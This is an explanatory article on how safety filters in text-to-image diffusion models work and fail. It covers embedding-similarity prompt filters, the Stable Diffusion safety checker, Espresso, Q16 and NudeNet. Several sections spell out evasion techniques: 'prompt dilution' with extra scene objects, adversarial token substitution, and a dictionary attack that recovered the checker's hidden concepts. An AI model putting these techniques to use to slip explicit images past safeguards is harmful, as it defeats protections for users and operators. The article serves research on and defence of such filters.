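# Embedding similarity filters and NudeNet: how unsafe prompts and images are blocked in text-to-image diffusion models

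## How a prompt becomes an image, and where it can be checked

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The best-studied example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released publicly in August 2022. These models learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, including pornography and gore. In the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser warn that the training data contain adult material and that the model is unfit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

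A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks particular prompts or pictures, whereas other methods retrain or steer the model so that it no longer draws certain things. Many filters turn the prompt or picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure its similarity to the embeddings of blocked concepts such as "nude". Others use a detector trained to recognise unsafe content in pictures. Researchers in this field most often use NudeNet, an open-source program that finds and labels exposed and covered body parts. Where a filter can fail depends on its position in the process from prompt to picture.

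### From words to picture

Calvin University's course notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* follows the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through the first part of image generation. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries. "Puppy" is number 6829. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and end of the sequence, which it pads to 77 positions if it is too short and cuts if it is too long.

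The text encoder then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. It passes all 77 sums through a transformer, a network whose layers let each position draw information from other positions through an operation called attention. The output is a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. The row for "puppy" reflects the words before it as well as the word itself.

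*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which the model works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, instead of pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the 786,432 for the pixels. The program first fills the latent with noise, which is random numbers generated from a seed. A network called a U-Net then estimates the noise in the latent, and a scheduler subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps typically run 50 times.

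The prompt enters at every pass, through cross-attention. Each region of the latent yields a query vector, and each row of the text table yields a key and a value. The U-Net compares queries with keys and gives each region a mixture of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. This is how the word "puppy" comes to shape one part of the canvas more than another. To strengthen the effect, the U-Net makes two noise estimates per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and the program exaggerates the difference:

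guided estimate = empty estimate + η × (prompt estimate − empty estimate)

The factor η is usually about 7.5. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass, producing the image of the puppy.

Newer generators follow the same outline with different components. Some replace the U-Net with a transformer, and some use flow matching, which *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as learning a continuous path from noise to data rather than reversing a fixed noising process. Flux.1 has two text encoders instead of one. A filter built on one text encoder's embeddings therefore may not work with a newer generator unless it is retrained.

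### Why a text can be compared with an image

The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One encoder takes images and the other takes text. Both project their output to vectors of the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in the same space.

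Training gives the distances in that space their meaning. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 picture-text pairs. For each batch, the program computed the similarity of every picture with every text, which gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the correct pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. After enough batches, a caption lands near the pictures it would suit. The same should hold for a single word. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that one can expect the text embedding of "nudity" to lie near the image embeddings of nude pictures. This is not guaranteed, because CLIP learned which texts and pictures go together on the web, so closeness can also reflect an association that has nothing to do with what a picture shows.

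The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 768, and a prompt had the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a blocked concept had (1, 2, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would block this prompt. For an unrelated concept with the embedding (2, 0, −2), the products add up to 4 + 0 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in the prompt's embedding changes neither result, because the similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

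This arithmetic needs one vector per prompt, but the text encoder outputs 77. CLIP uses the vector at the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which follows the last word and can therefore draw on the whole prompt. Each position in the encoder can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector for "picture" in the example contains nothing about a puppy. Radford and colleagues compared the EOS vector with images during training, which pushed the content of the whole caption into it.

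*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the EOS row collects information from the whole prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ordinary photo captions and attack prompts designed to get past safety measures. In every prompt, the EOS token drew on the other tokens more than any other token did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the restriction on attention lets earlier tokens draw on fewer words. A more informative measurement is the share of the EOS token's attention that went to words that carry meaning, which was roughly four fifths in the captions and about three quarters in the attack prompts. The paper also describes attention as diffuse in the first six layers and focused in the last six, but the values barely differ (0.813 and 0.821 for the captions).

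The same gathering pattern appeared in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in both encoders of Flux.1. One of the Flux.1 encoders is T5, a language model trained only on text, so a filter can compare T5 embeddings with each other but not with images.

The EOS row is still only a summary of the prompt. According to the model card, the U-Net receives every row of the encoder's output. A prompt filter that reads only the EOS row therefore uses less information about the prompt than the U-Net uses to generate the image.

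### Three places for a check

The prompt is the earliest place to check for unsafe content. A prompt filter examines the words and their embedding, and it uses very little compute because it can refuse a prompt before denoising starts. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* lists similarity to a set of forbidden words, computed at the embedding stage, as one of the two main approaches in research on safety checkers.

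A prompt filter checks the text without knowing the seed, which also affects whether the image is unsafe. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images with different seeds for each prompt in several collections and had a vision-language model label them. In I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts from real users that tend to produce inappropriate images, only 32% of the images were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten. At least half of the prompts therefore produced both safe and unsafe images, and a filter that sees only the text cannot correctly classify every image from those prompts.

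A check during denoising reads the unfinished latent or the U-Net's internal signals, which already depend on both prompt and seed. It requires running only the steps up to that point. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 6.6 seconds for all 50 steps on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and 1.9 seconds when the program stopped after step 15. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) observe in *GuardPaint* that most existing safeguards do not intervene at this stage.

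The last place to check is the finished image. An image checker examines what the user would actually get, however innocent or garbled the prompt, but it can run only after the whole generation. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) counts this as the main drawback, since the system uses time and computing power on a picture that it then throws away. How much is wasted depends on the generator. On the same graphics card, Li and colleagues timed a full run at 2.4 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 62 seconds for Z-Image, a more recent model. This time is wasted only if the image is blocked. A permitted request needs the full run anyway, so the check adds only its own running time.

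The literature often discusses two image checkers that readers tend to confuse, the Stable Diffusion safety checker and NudeNet. They work differently, so a result for one is not evidence about the other. The safety checker is a CLIP-based similarity filter that compares the image's embedding with those of 17 blocked concepts, as Rando and colleagues worked out from its code. CompVis distributes it as a separate model file inside the Stable Diffusion 1.4 release. NudeNet, which comes from a different project, detects body parts and marks where they are in the image, without comparing anything with a text embedding.

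### Counting a filter's mistakes

Every filter makes two kinds of error. A miss is unsafe content that it lets through, and a false alarm is harmless content that it blocks. Take an invented filter that handles 1,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

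Recall, which some papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of blocked items that are actually unsafe, 80 of 125, or 0.64. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.71 and drops sharply if either is low. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that the filter blocks, 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 93.5%, but a filter that blocked nothing would reach 90% on the same requests.

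Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are. If the same filter, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, handled 10,000 requests of which 100 were unsafe, it would still catch 80 of them. But it would also block 495 harmless requests, and precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.14. Test sets in this field often contain as many unsafe prompts as safe ones, or nearly as many, so precision is higher on them than it would be on a public service where most requests are harmless.

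All these figures also depend on the threshold, since a lower one catches more unsafe items but raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, covers every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe item scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one. If two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two safe ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On I2P, Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for a plain list of forbidden words and 0.82 for OpenAI's moderation model given only the prompt.

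AUC does not measure how many harmless prompts a filter blocks at the threshold an operator uses. Li and colleagues therefore set each filter's threshold so that it blocks at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, and then compare recall.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers disagree about what makes an item unsafe. Liu and colleagues label the image that a prompt produced with a given seed, so blocking an obscene prompt counts as a false positive if the image was harmless. Li and colleagues count a risky prompt as unsafe whether or not it produced an unsafe image, so the same refusal counts as correct.

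## Comparing a prompt with a list of blocked concepts

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) gives Midjourney, a commercial image generator, as an example of a service that refuses prompts containing certain words. Checking such a list takes almost no compute, but it depends on spelling. A program that searches for the string "gun" allows "pistol" and blocks "the race has begun". An embedding filter keeps the list but measures similarity in meaning instead of searching for strings, so "pistol" should count as close to "gun".

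### The rule

A basic similarity filter works in four steps:

1. Before the service opens, the operator runs the text encoder on every blocked concept, scales each embedding to length 1 and stores it.
2. When a prompt arrives, the filter computes its embedding and scales it in the same way.
3. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between the prompt and each stored concept. For vectors of length 1, this is just the sum of the products of their matching entries.
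4. It takes the highest of these similarities and blocks the prompt if that value exceeds the threshold.

With *e* for the scaled embedding, *p* for the prompt, *c* for a blocked concept and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

block *p* if max over *c* of *e*(*p*) · *e*(*c*) > τ

The filter blocks a prompt if it matches any concept on the list. Adding a concept can therefore raise a prompt's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the filter still blocks every prompt it blocked before, and it may also block more prompts, both unsafe and safe.

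The comparison adds little computation because the generator has to run its text encoder anyway. Comparing one prompt with 578 concepts takes about 444,000 multiplications if each embedding has 768 numbers, which is trivial for a graphics card. The operator can also block a new concept by computing one more embedding, without training anything. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues give the example of a new president's name after an election.

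*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the blocking rule correctly in its text, but the inequality in its formula is reversed. As printed, the formula discards a prompt if its similarity to any unsafe concept is below the threshold. This would block almost all prompts, because nearly every prompt is unlike at least one concept on a long list. The formula in *Latent Guard* also blocks small values, but correctly, because it uses cosine distance (1 minus the similarity).

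### Why other words weaken the signal

A blocked concept is usually a word or two, while a prompt describes a whole scene. The filter compares the concept with a single vector for the whole prompt, so all the words in the prompt affect the result.

An idealised example shows how much. Let *u* be the unit vector of the unsafe concept and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ the unit vectors of *n* unrelated words. Suppose that the encoder simply adds them up, and that they are all orthogonal, meaning that the similarity between any two of them is 0:

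*p* = *u* + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ

The product *p* · *u* is 1, because *u* · *u* = 1 and all the other products are 0. The squared length of *p* is *n* + 1, because each of the *n* + 1 vectors contributes 1. The similarity is therefore:

cos(*p*, *u*) = 1/√(*n* + 1)

The concept alone scores 1. Adding three unrelated words lowers the score to 0.5, and adding eight lowers it to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.8, one extra word would hide the concept, since the score would fall to 0.71. A word list does not have this weakness, because "gun" is as easy to find among forty words as among two. Extra objects in a picture dilute an image embedding much as extra words dilute a prompt embedding.

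In real encoders, the embeddings of unrelated texts are far from orthogonal. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 photo captions with one another using CLIP's text encoder and found an average similarity of 0.51. The embeddings occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. If unrelated texts were orthogonal, a harmless prompt would score exactly 0, and an operator could set the threshold at 0.1 to catch one unsafe word among 98 others without blocking harmless prompts.

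The model can take this into account. Suppose any two different words have a similarity of 0.5, and the encoder still adds their vectors. The scores then become:

| Words in the prompt | Orthogonal words: one unsafe | Orthogonal words: none unsafe | Similarity 0.5: one unsafe | Similarity 0.5: none unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

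The unsafe prompt's score now falls more slowly as the prompt gets longer, but the harmless prompt's score rises, and both approach 0.71. At nine words, the scores differ by less than 0.1. Since real words vary in their similarity to a given concept, some harmless prompts will score higher than some unsafe ones.

Adding up word vectors also only roughly describes what CLIP does. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested it on 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp". They embedded each word in a short phrase ("a photo of a bird"), then compared the sum of the two embeddings with a joint embedding of both words. The average similarity was 0.87 for ViT-L/14, the size of CLIP model in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They conclude that CLIP's text encoder nearly matches a model that ignores word order. This overstates the fit, because the two separate phrases already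 had a similarity of 0.65 to each other, so either phrase alone would have a similarity of about 0.91 to the sum, higher than the joint embedding's 0.87.

Adding up word vectors would give the same result for "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) shows that CLIP's text embeddings do record which attribute belongs to which object, since a simple trained classifier can recover it. A filter that computes only a prompt's similarity to the word "nude" may not use that information.

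An unsafe word probably also raises the score less when it comes late in a long prompt than when it comes at the start. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of image captions. The copies added no information, but every CLIP-style model they tested became worse at matching captions with pictures. *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP gains little from text beyond about 20 tokens. Both experiments measured image search, not filtering, but a filter compares the same kind of embedding.

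### Results on CoPro

To test filters on blocked concepts, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues built CoPro (short for Concepts and Prompts), which contains 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, produced the concepts and wrote prompts of at most 20 words around them. There are 56,526 of these explicit prompts, each of which was supposed to contain the exact concept word. Every explicit prompt has three variants:

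- In the synonym version, a synonym replaces the concept.
- In the adversarial version, 20 machine-chosen tokens replace the concept. An optimisation program picked them to keep the prompt's embedding close to the original.
- In the safe version, the language model rewrote the prompt without the harmful content. "A man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed".

CoPro is still in use. *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) uses it to test safety across seven categories, including harassment and violence.

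The researchers trained their own filter on 578 of the concepts and held back the other 145. They compared it with several simpler filters, including a word list that searches for the concepts as strings and a filter that applies the basic similarity rule to raw CLIP embeddings. Another used BERTScore, which compares two texts by pairing each token with the most similar one in the other text and averaging the similarities. Of these three, the two similarity filters learned only a threshold from CoPro and the word list learned nothing, so for them the two groups differ only in which concepts they contain.

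| Filter | 578 concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | 145 concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, accuracy | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.494 |
| Raw CLIP, accuracy | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.533 |
| BERTScore, accuracy | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.509 | 0.739 | 0.594 | 0.512 |
| Raw CLIP, AUC | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.596 | 0.560 |
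| BERTScore, AUC | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 | 0.832 | 0.622 | 0.556 |

Half the prompts in each test are safe, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the recall minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the accuracy minus 1. For raw CLIP with the 578 concepts, that difference is 26 percentage points on explicit prompts, 11 on synonyms and 1 on adversarial prompts, where the filter blocked harmful and safe prompts at almost the same rate.

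The synonym result is the most damaging, because handling synonyms is the main reason to use embeddings. With 578 concepts, raw CLIP and the word list scored almost the same, at 0.557 and 0.549. CLIP's advantage was larger with the shorter list, but its score of 0.572 was still poor. The word list did better than chance partly because some of the synonyms were themselves on the list, as the paper notes.

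CLIP's AUC fell from 0.697 to 0.504 on the adversarial prompts, so the 20 tokens must have reproduced the original embedding only approximately, at least in the vector that the filter compared. An exact match would have left the AUC unchanged.

The word list's errors on explicit prompts are mostly false alarms. These prompts should contain the exact concept, so a string search should catch nearly all of them. If it caught every one, an accuracy of 0.805 would mean it also blocked 39% of the safe prompts. For the list of 145 concepts, the figure would be 21%. This difference is consistent with longer lists generally producing more accidental matches.

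Word lists can look much better in other tests. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a keyword list covering the 14 kinds of risk in its own set of 6,432 prompts. Without a filter, 79% of the prompts produced at least one risky picture in two attempts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The keyword list reduced this to 12%, and a trained text classifier reduced it to 17%. But the researchers wrote the list for these prompts, after GPT-4o had reworded them to make the risk clear. The test also included no harmless prompts, so a list that blocked everything would have scored best.

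CoPro has weaknesses too, because its labels describe the text and most of its unsafe prompts do not produce unsafe images. When Liu, Khakzar and colleagues generated images from the 8,172 explicit test prompts, NudeNet and a second image classifier marked only 1,896 of them (23%) as inappropriate. When Liu, Zhang and Long labelled each CoPro prompt by the image it produced, as they did for I2P, their word list had an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.68.

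CoPro's safe prompts probably include few about grim subjects, such as a war memorial or a surgical operation, because the language model was instructed to write a "very positive statement". Real users write harmless prompts about such subjects, and a filter might block them more often than it blocks the safe prompts in CoPro.

### Topic and harm

CLIP learned to recognise what a text is about by matching captions with pictures, but this training didn't reward it for separating harmful texts from harmless ones. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are similar. When Liu, Khakzar and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of CoPro prompts in two dimensions, the safe and unsafe ones were mixed together. CLIP's text encoder may still capture the information needed to tell them apart, since the filter the team trained on top of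 it reached an AUC of 0.985 on explicit prompts.

A filter can also block a harmless prompt because it mentions a blocked concept. The instructions for building CoPro include a caption about a protester whose sign has the word "fascism" crossed out, which was given to the language model as an example of what not to write. Neither a filter that measures closeness to "fascism" nor a word list can directly distinguish this caption from one describing a fascist rally.

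Results on I2P are the clearest sign that similarity measures something other than harm. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues mixed I2P prompts with harmless photo captions and measured an AUC of 0.299 for raw CLIP, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. In about 70% of pairs, the harmless caption was closer to the blocked concepts than the I2P prompt was, so blocking the prompts with the lowest scores would have worked better than blocking those with the highest. BERTScore reached an AUC of 0.697 on the same mixture.

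A likely reason is that the two halves differ in style. Photo captions are short, plain sentences, and Lavoie and colleagues counted an average of 13.5 tokens in them. I2P prompts are much harder to read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,587 for these prompts, compared with 86 for their own reworded prompts. Higher perplexity means text that is harder for a language model to predict. A blocked concept is a plain word or short phrase, so its embedding may resemble that of a plain caption more than that of a jumbled prompt, regardless of what the caption or prompt describes.

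### Choosing a threshold

The scores of safe and unsafe prompts overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well. The AUC helps estimate how many extra false alarms result from avoiding a miss. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, raw CLIP's AUC of 0.697 on explicit prompts puts the peaks 0.73 standard deviations apart. The best possible accuracy would then be 0.64, close to the 0.628 that the researchers measured, so the estimate should be roughly right.

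| Threshold | Harmless prompts blocked | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5% | 82% |
| High | 20% | 54% |
| Medium | 50% | 23% |
| Low | 70% | 10% |

On a service where 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, the very high threshold would catch 18 of them and block 495 harmless requests. The low threshold would catch about 90 and block 6,930 harmless requests.

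## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion applies the similarity rule to the finished picture instead of the prompt. If the picture's embedding is too close to any of the 17 blocked concepts, the user gets a black image. Because the concepts are words and short phrases, the developers did not need a collection of explicit pictures to build the checker.

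They published the code without explaining it, so Rando and colleagues worked out the method in September 2022 by reading the code. Stability AI had announced Stable Diffusion on August 10, 2022, at first only for researchers, and released it to everyone 12 days later. The researchers' version had no checker until three days before the public release.

### From picture to decision

Stable Diffusion needs only CLIP's text encoder, so the safety checker must include an image encoder. This is why the model file in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is 1.22 gigabytes, although the concept embeddings contain only 15,360 numbers. The image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a large transformer that divides a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and processes them much as a text encoder processes words.

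The check has four steps:

1. The program shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusts the pixel values to match CLIP's training data.
2. The image encoder turns the result into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three "special care" concepts, which stand for children. If any of the three similarities exceeds its threshold, an adjustment δ changes from 0 to 0.01.
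4. The program computes the similarity with each of the 17 blocked concepts and blocks the picture if any score is above 0.

With *x* for the picture's embedding, *c* for a blocked concept and τ for that concept's threshold, the score is:

score = cos(*x*, *c*) − τ + δ

Each concept has its own threshold. One is 0.18, nine are 0.19, one is 0.20, five are 0.21 and one is 0.22. Lambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a note written for a model's documentation, describes these values as "hand-engineered". It also wrongly describes the checker as comparing "class probability", because the code computes no probabilities.

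A threshold of about 0.2 can work for comparing pictures with texts because CLIP gives such pairs low similarities. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's picture embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate cones, so even the embeddings of a picture and its own caption point in rather different directions. They also found that unrelated captions have an average similarity of about 0.5, so the same threshold would be useless for comparing two texts. All 17 thresholds lie within 0.04 of each other, and an adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of that range.

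Suppose two pictures both have a similarity of 0.205 to a blocked concept with a threshold of 0.21, and only the second appears to show a child:

| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a special-care concept (threshold 0.20) | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Adjustment δ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score for the blocked concept | 0.205 − 0.21 = −0.005 | 0.205 − 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Result | Shown | Black image |

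The adjustment does not accumulate, so a picture close to all three special-care concepts gets the same 0.01 as a picture close to one. The code also rounds each score to three decimals before testing it. A picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 therefore passes.

The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix swaps the two values of the adjustment, δ. It sets δ to 0 if the picture is close to a special-care concept and to 0.01 if it is not. This would make the checker stricter with all pictures except those that seem to show children, which contradicts the paper's own description. The released code, in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs Stable Diffusion, matches the description. It starts the adjustment at 0 and sets it to 0.01 once a special-care score is positive. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reproduces the 2022 version of the code,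 which has the same lines, so the discrepancy does not come from a later correction to the code. The function name "cosine_distance" could also mislead anyone rebuilding the checker, because the function measures similarity, and higher values mean that the picture and the concept are closer.

### Recovering the hidden concepts

The released files contain the blocked concepts only as embeddings, 17 lists of 768 numbers, so someone reading them cannot tell what the checker blocks. There is no simple way to reverse CLIP's text encoder and recover words from an embedding, but it is easy to encode many guesses.

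Rando and colleagues identified the concepts with a dictionary attack, a method also used to recover passwords. They combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of swear words and the names of body parts and large Reddit forums. They then ran the text encoder on every entry and compared the results with the hidden embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 meant that they had found the concept.

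For concepts of more than one word, the researchers looked at the ten words whose embeddings came closest and combined them by hand. This works because CLIP gives a nearly correct guess a nearly correct embedding. It would not work with a cryptographic hash, the scrambled form in which computers normally store passwords, because any error in the guess produces a completely different hash.

The hardest part may have been finding out which version of CLIP to use. The developers had not documented the version, and the researchers found it in a proposed code change not yet merged. Running the encoder on the whole dictionary took about a minute on one graphics card, which cost less than a dollar to rent.

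The attack recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly. For the others, the researchers had guesses with similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. They later learned that LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data, had put a plain list of the concepts online without linking to it from anywhere. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. One guess, with a similarity of 0.93, referred to an unclothed person, while the actual phrase referred to a child, so the most important part of the concept had barely changed the embedding. The list contained five special-care concepts, and the researchers could not explain why Stable Diffusion uses only three.

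All 17 blocked concepts concern nudity or sex, not violence, gore or other disturbing subjects. When the researchers generated violent pictures, including some of children, the checker did not block them. The special-care step made no difference because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts, and a violent picture without nudity is not close enough to any of them.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the list to minimise users' exposure to explicit words. Lambert's note gives a different reason, that hiding the concepts makes people less likely to reverse-engineer the filter.

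Rando and colleagues called the first reason valid but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. Companies that built products on Stable Diffusion could not see that violence was missing from the list, so they had no reason to add a filter for it. The researchers also worried that developers could use hidden concepts for censorship, and they cited a long-standing principle of computer security that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. The second reason is even weaker, because the attack took a minute. An operator could also protect readers from explicit words by publishing the list behind a warning, and could describe the categories ("nudity and sex, no violence") without using explicit words.

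### What gets through and what gets blocked

Adding unrelated objects to a picture lowers its similarity to a blocked concept, for the same reason that adding unrelated words to a prompt does. Rando and colleagues called this "prompt dilution", because the user adds the objects by adding details to the prompt. Explicit pictures of a single person usually failed the check, but about half passed when a similar figure was only part of a street scene.

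The method requires no knowledge of the hidden concepts, so hiding them gave no protection against it. It requires no technical skill either, and a user can apply it by accident. If a picture has a similarity of 0.24 to a concept and the threshold is 0.19, the picture passes once other objects in it reduce the similarity by just over a fifth.

The researchers suggested splitting the image into separate objects and checking each one, so that harmless objects would not dilute the explicit one. The encoder would then have to run once per object, and each extra check could raise a false alarm. They also suggested retraining CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding, and adding a prompt filter.

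False alarms can depend on who is in the picture. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of a well-known politician jumping into a pool in swimwear, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures, although none was explicit. When they replaced the politician with another politician, an actress, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, the checker blocked nothing. Every blocked picture they showed had exceeded the threshold for a general term for unsafe content, rather than one for a body part. CLIP had apparently learned to associate this politician with that term. They found this case by chance, so it shows that such associations exist but does not measure how common they are.

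Some false alarms have no obvious cause. Abstract pictures posted by a Twitter user matched both a special-care concept and a blocked concept, though they showed no recognisable person. Boykis got a black image when trying to generate dolphins for a blog post, and could not find out which concept had caused it. The code computes a score for every concept but returns only a yes or no for each picture. The accompanying warning suggests trying a different prompt or seed, which is reasonable advice after a false alarm but also encourages someone who wants an explicit picture to keep trying until one passes.

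Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, decided against using the checker to measure how many inappropriate pictures a model produces, because its false-alarm rate was too high, but still considered it suitable for warning users and hiding pictures that might be inappropriate. False alarms are a smaller problem for that use because a user can usually generate another picture, whereas in an experiment they make a safe model look unsafe.

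### Espresso: comparing with an acceptable concept

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the safety checker is easy to evade because it measures closeness only to unacceptable concepts. An attacker can move the picture's embedding in any direction that takes it far enough from those concepts. The paper's own image checker also uses CLIP, but it compares the picture with an acceptable concept as well.

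The operator chooses an acceptable concept for each unacceptable one. It can be the opposite, such as "peaceful" for "violence". For a copyrighted character it can be the general category, such as "robot" for R2-D2. If *u* is the picture's similarity to the unacceptable concept and *a* its similarity to the acceptable one, the filter computes:

probability of unacceptable = exp(100*u*) / (exp(100*u*) + exp(100*a*))

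It blocks the picture if this probability is above one half, which happens whenever *u* is greater than *a*. The factor of 100 is CLIP's usual scaling. It pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1 but doesn't change whether the picture is blocked. For *u* = 0.22 and *a* = 0.20, the probability is 0.88.

This helps against dilution. If unrelated objects reduce both similarities by a fifth, to 0.176 and 0.16, the picture falls below all of the safety checker's thresholds. Espresso still blocks it, with a probability of 0.83, because *u* is still greater than *a*. To get the picture through, an attacker needs to add something that resembles the acceptable concept more than the unacceptable one. For a filter that contrasts naked people with clothed people, a crowd of clothed bystanders might be enough.

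However, dropping the threshold can block images unrelated to either concept. A picture of a mountain may have a similarity of 0.12 to the unsafe concept and 0.11 to the acceptable one, so it has little to do with either. The formula gives it a probability of 0.73 and blocks it, whereas the safety checker would let it pass. How often this happens depends on the acceptable concept, which the operator has to choose for every new entry on the list.

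Das and colleagues then retrain CLIP to push the two concepts' text embeddings further apart while keeping ordinary prompts close to their pictures. This widens the gap between *u* and *a* for pictures that clearly show one or the other. In their tests, the attacker had a full copy of the generator and the filter. They report that Espresso was more effective and harder to evade than one other filter and seven methods that retrain the generator.

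### Q16: learning the reference vectors

The safety checker and Espresso both require someone to describe the unwanted content in words. Q16, which Schramowski and two colleagues introduced in 2022, instead learns its reference vectors from pictures. It is named after question 16 in a questionnaire for dataset publishers, about whether the data might offend viewers or cause them anxiety.

The researchers started with photographs that volunteers had rated for how morally good or bad their content was. They left CLIP unchanged and trained two vectors so that the objectionable photographs were closer to one and the acceptable photographs were closer to the other. To classify a new picture, Q16 computes its embedding and checks which vector is more similar. Espresso makes the same comparison, but Q16's vectors do not have to correspond to any word or phrase.

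One learned vector can cover many kinds of objectionable content, including violence, without listing them. But a dictionary attack would probably not reveal what the vector stands for, since there may be no phrase that matches it. Anyone who wants to know what Q16 blocks has to test it on pictures. An operator needs more rated photographs to make Q16 cover something new, but only another phrase to do the same with the safety checker.

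Q16 is mainly a research tool for counting unsafe pictures, and researchers often combine it with NudeNet because general moral ratings are a poor guide to nudity. Schramowski's tests counted a picture as inappropriate if either program flagged it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to ten pictures per I2P prompt in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*. They flagged 25% of the pictures from Flux.1 Dev and 46% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These figures include both programs' false alarms, so they may overstate how many pictures were unsafe.

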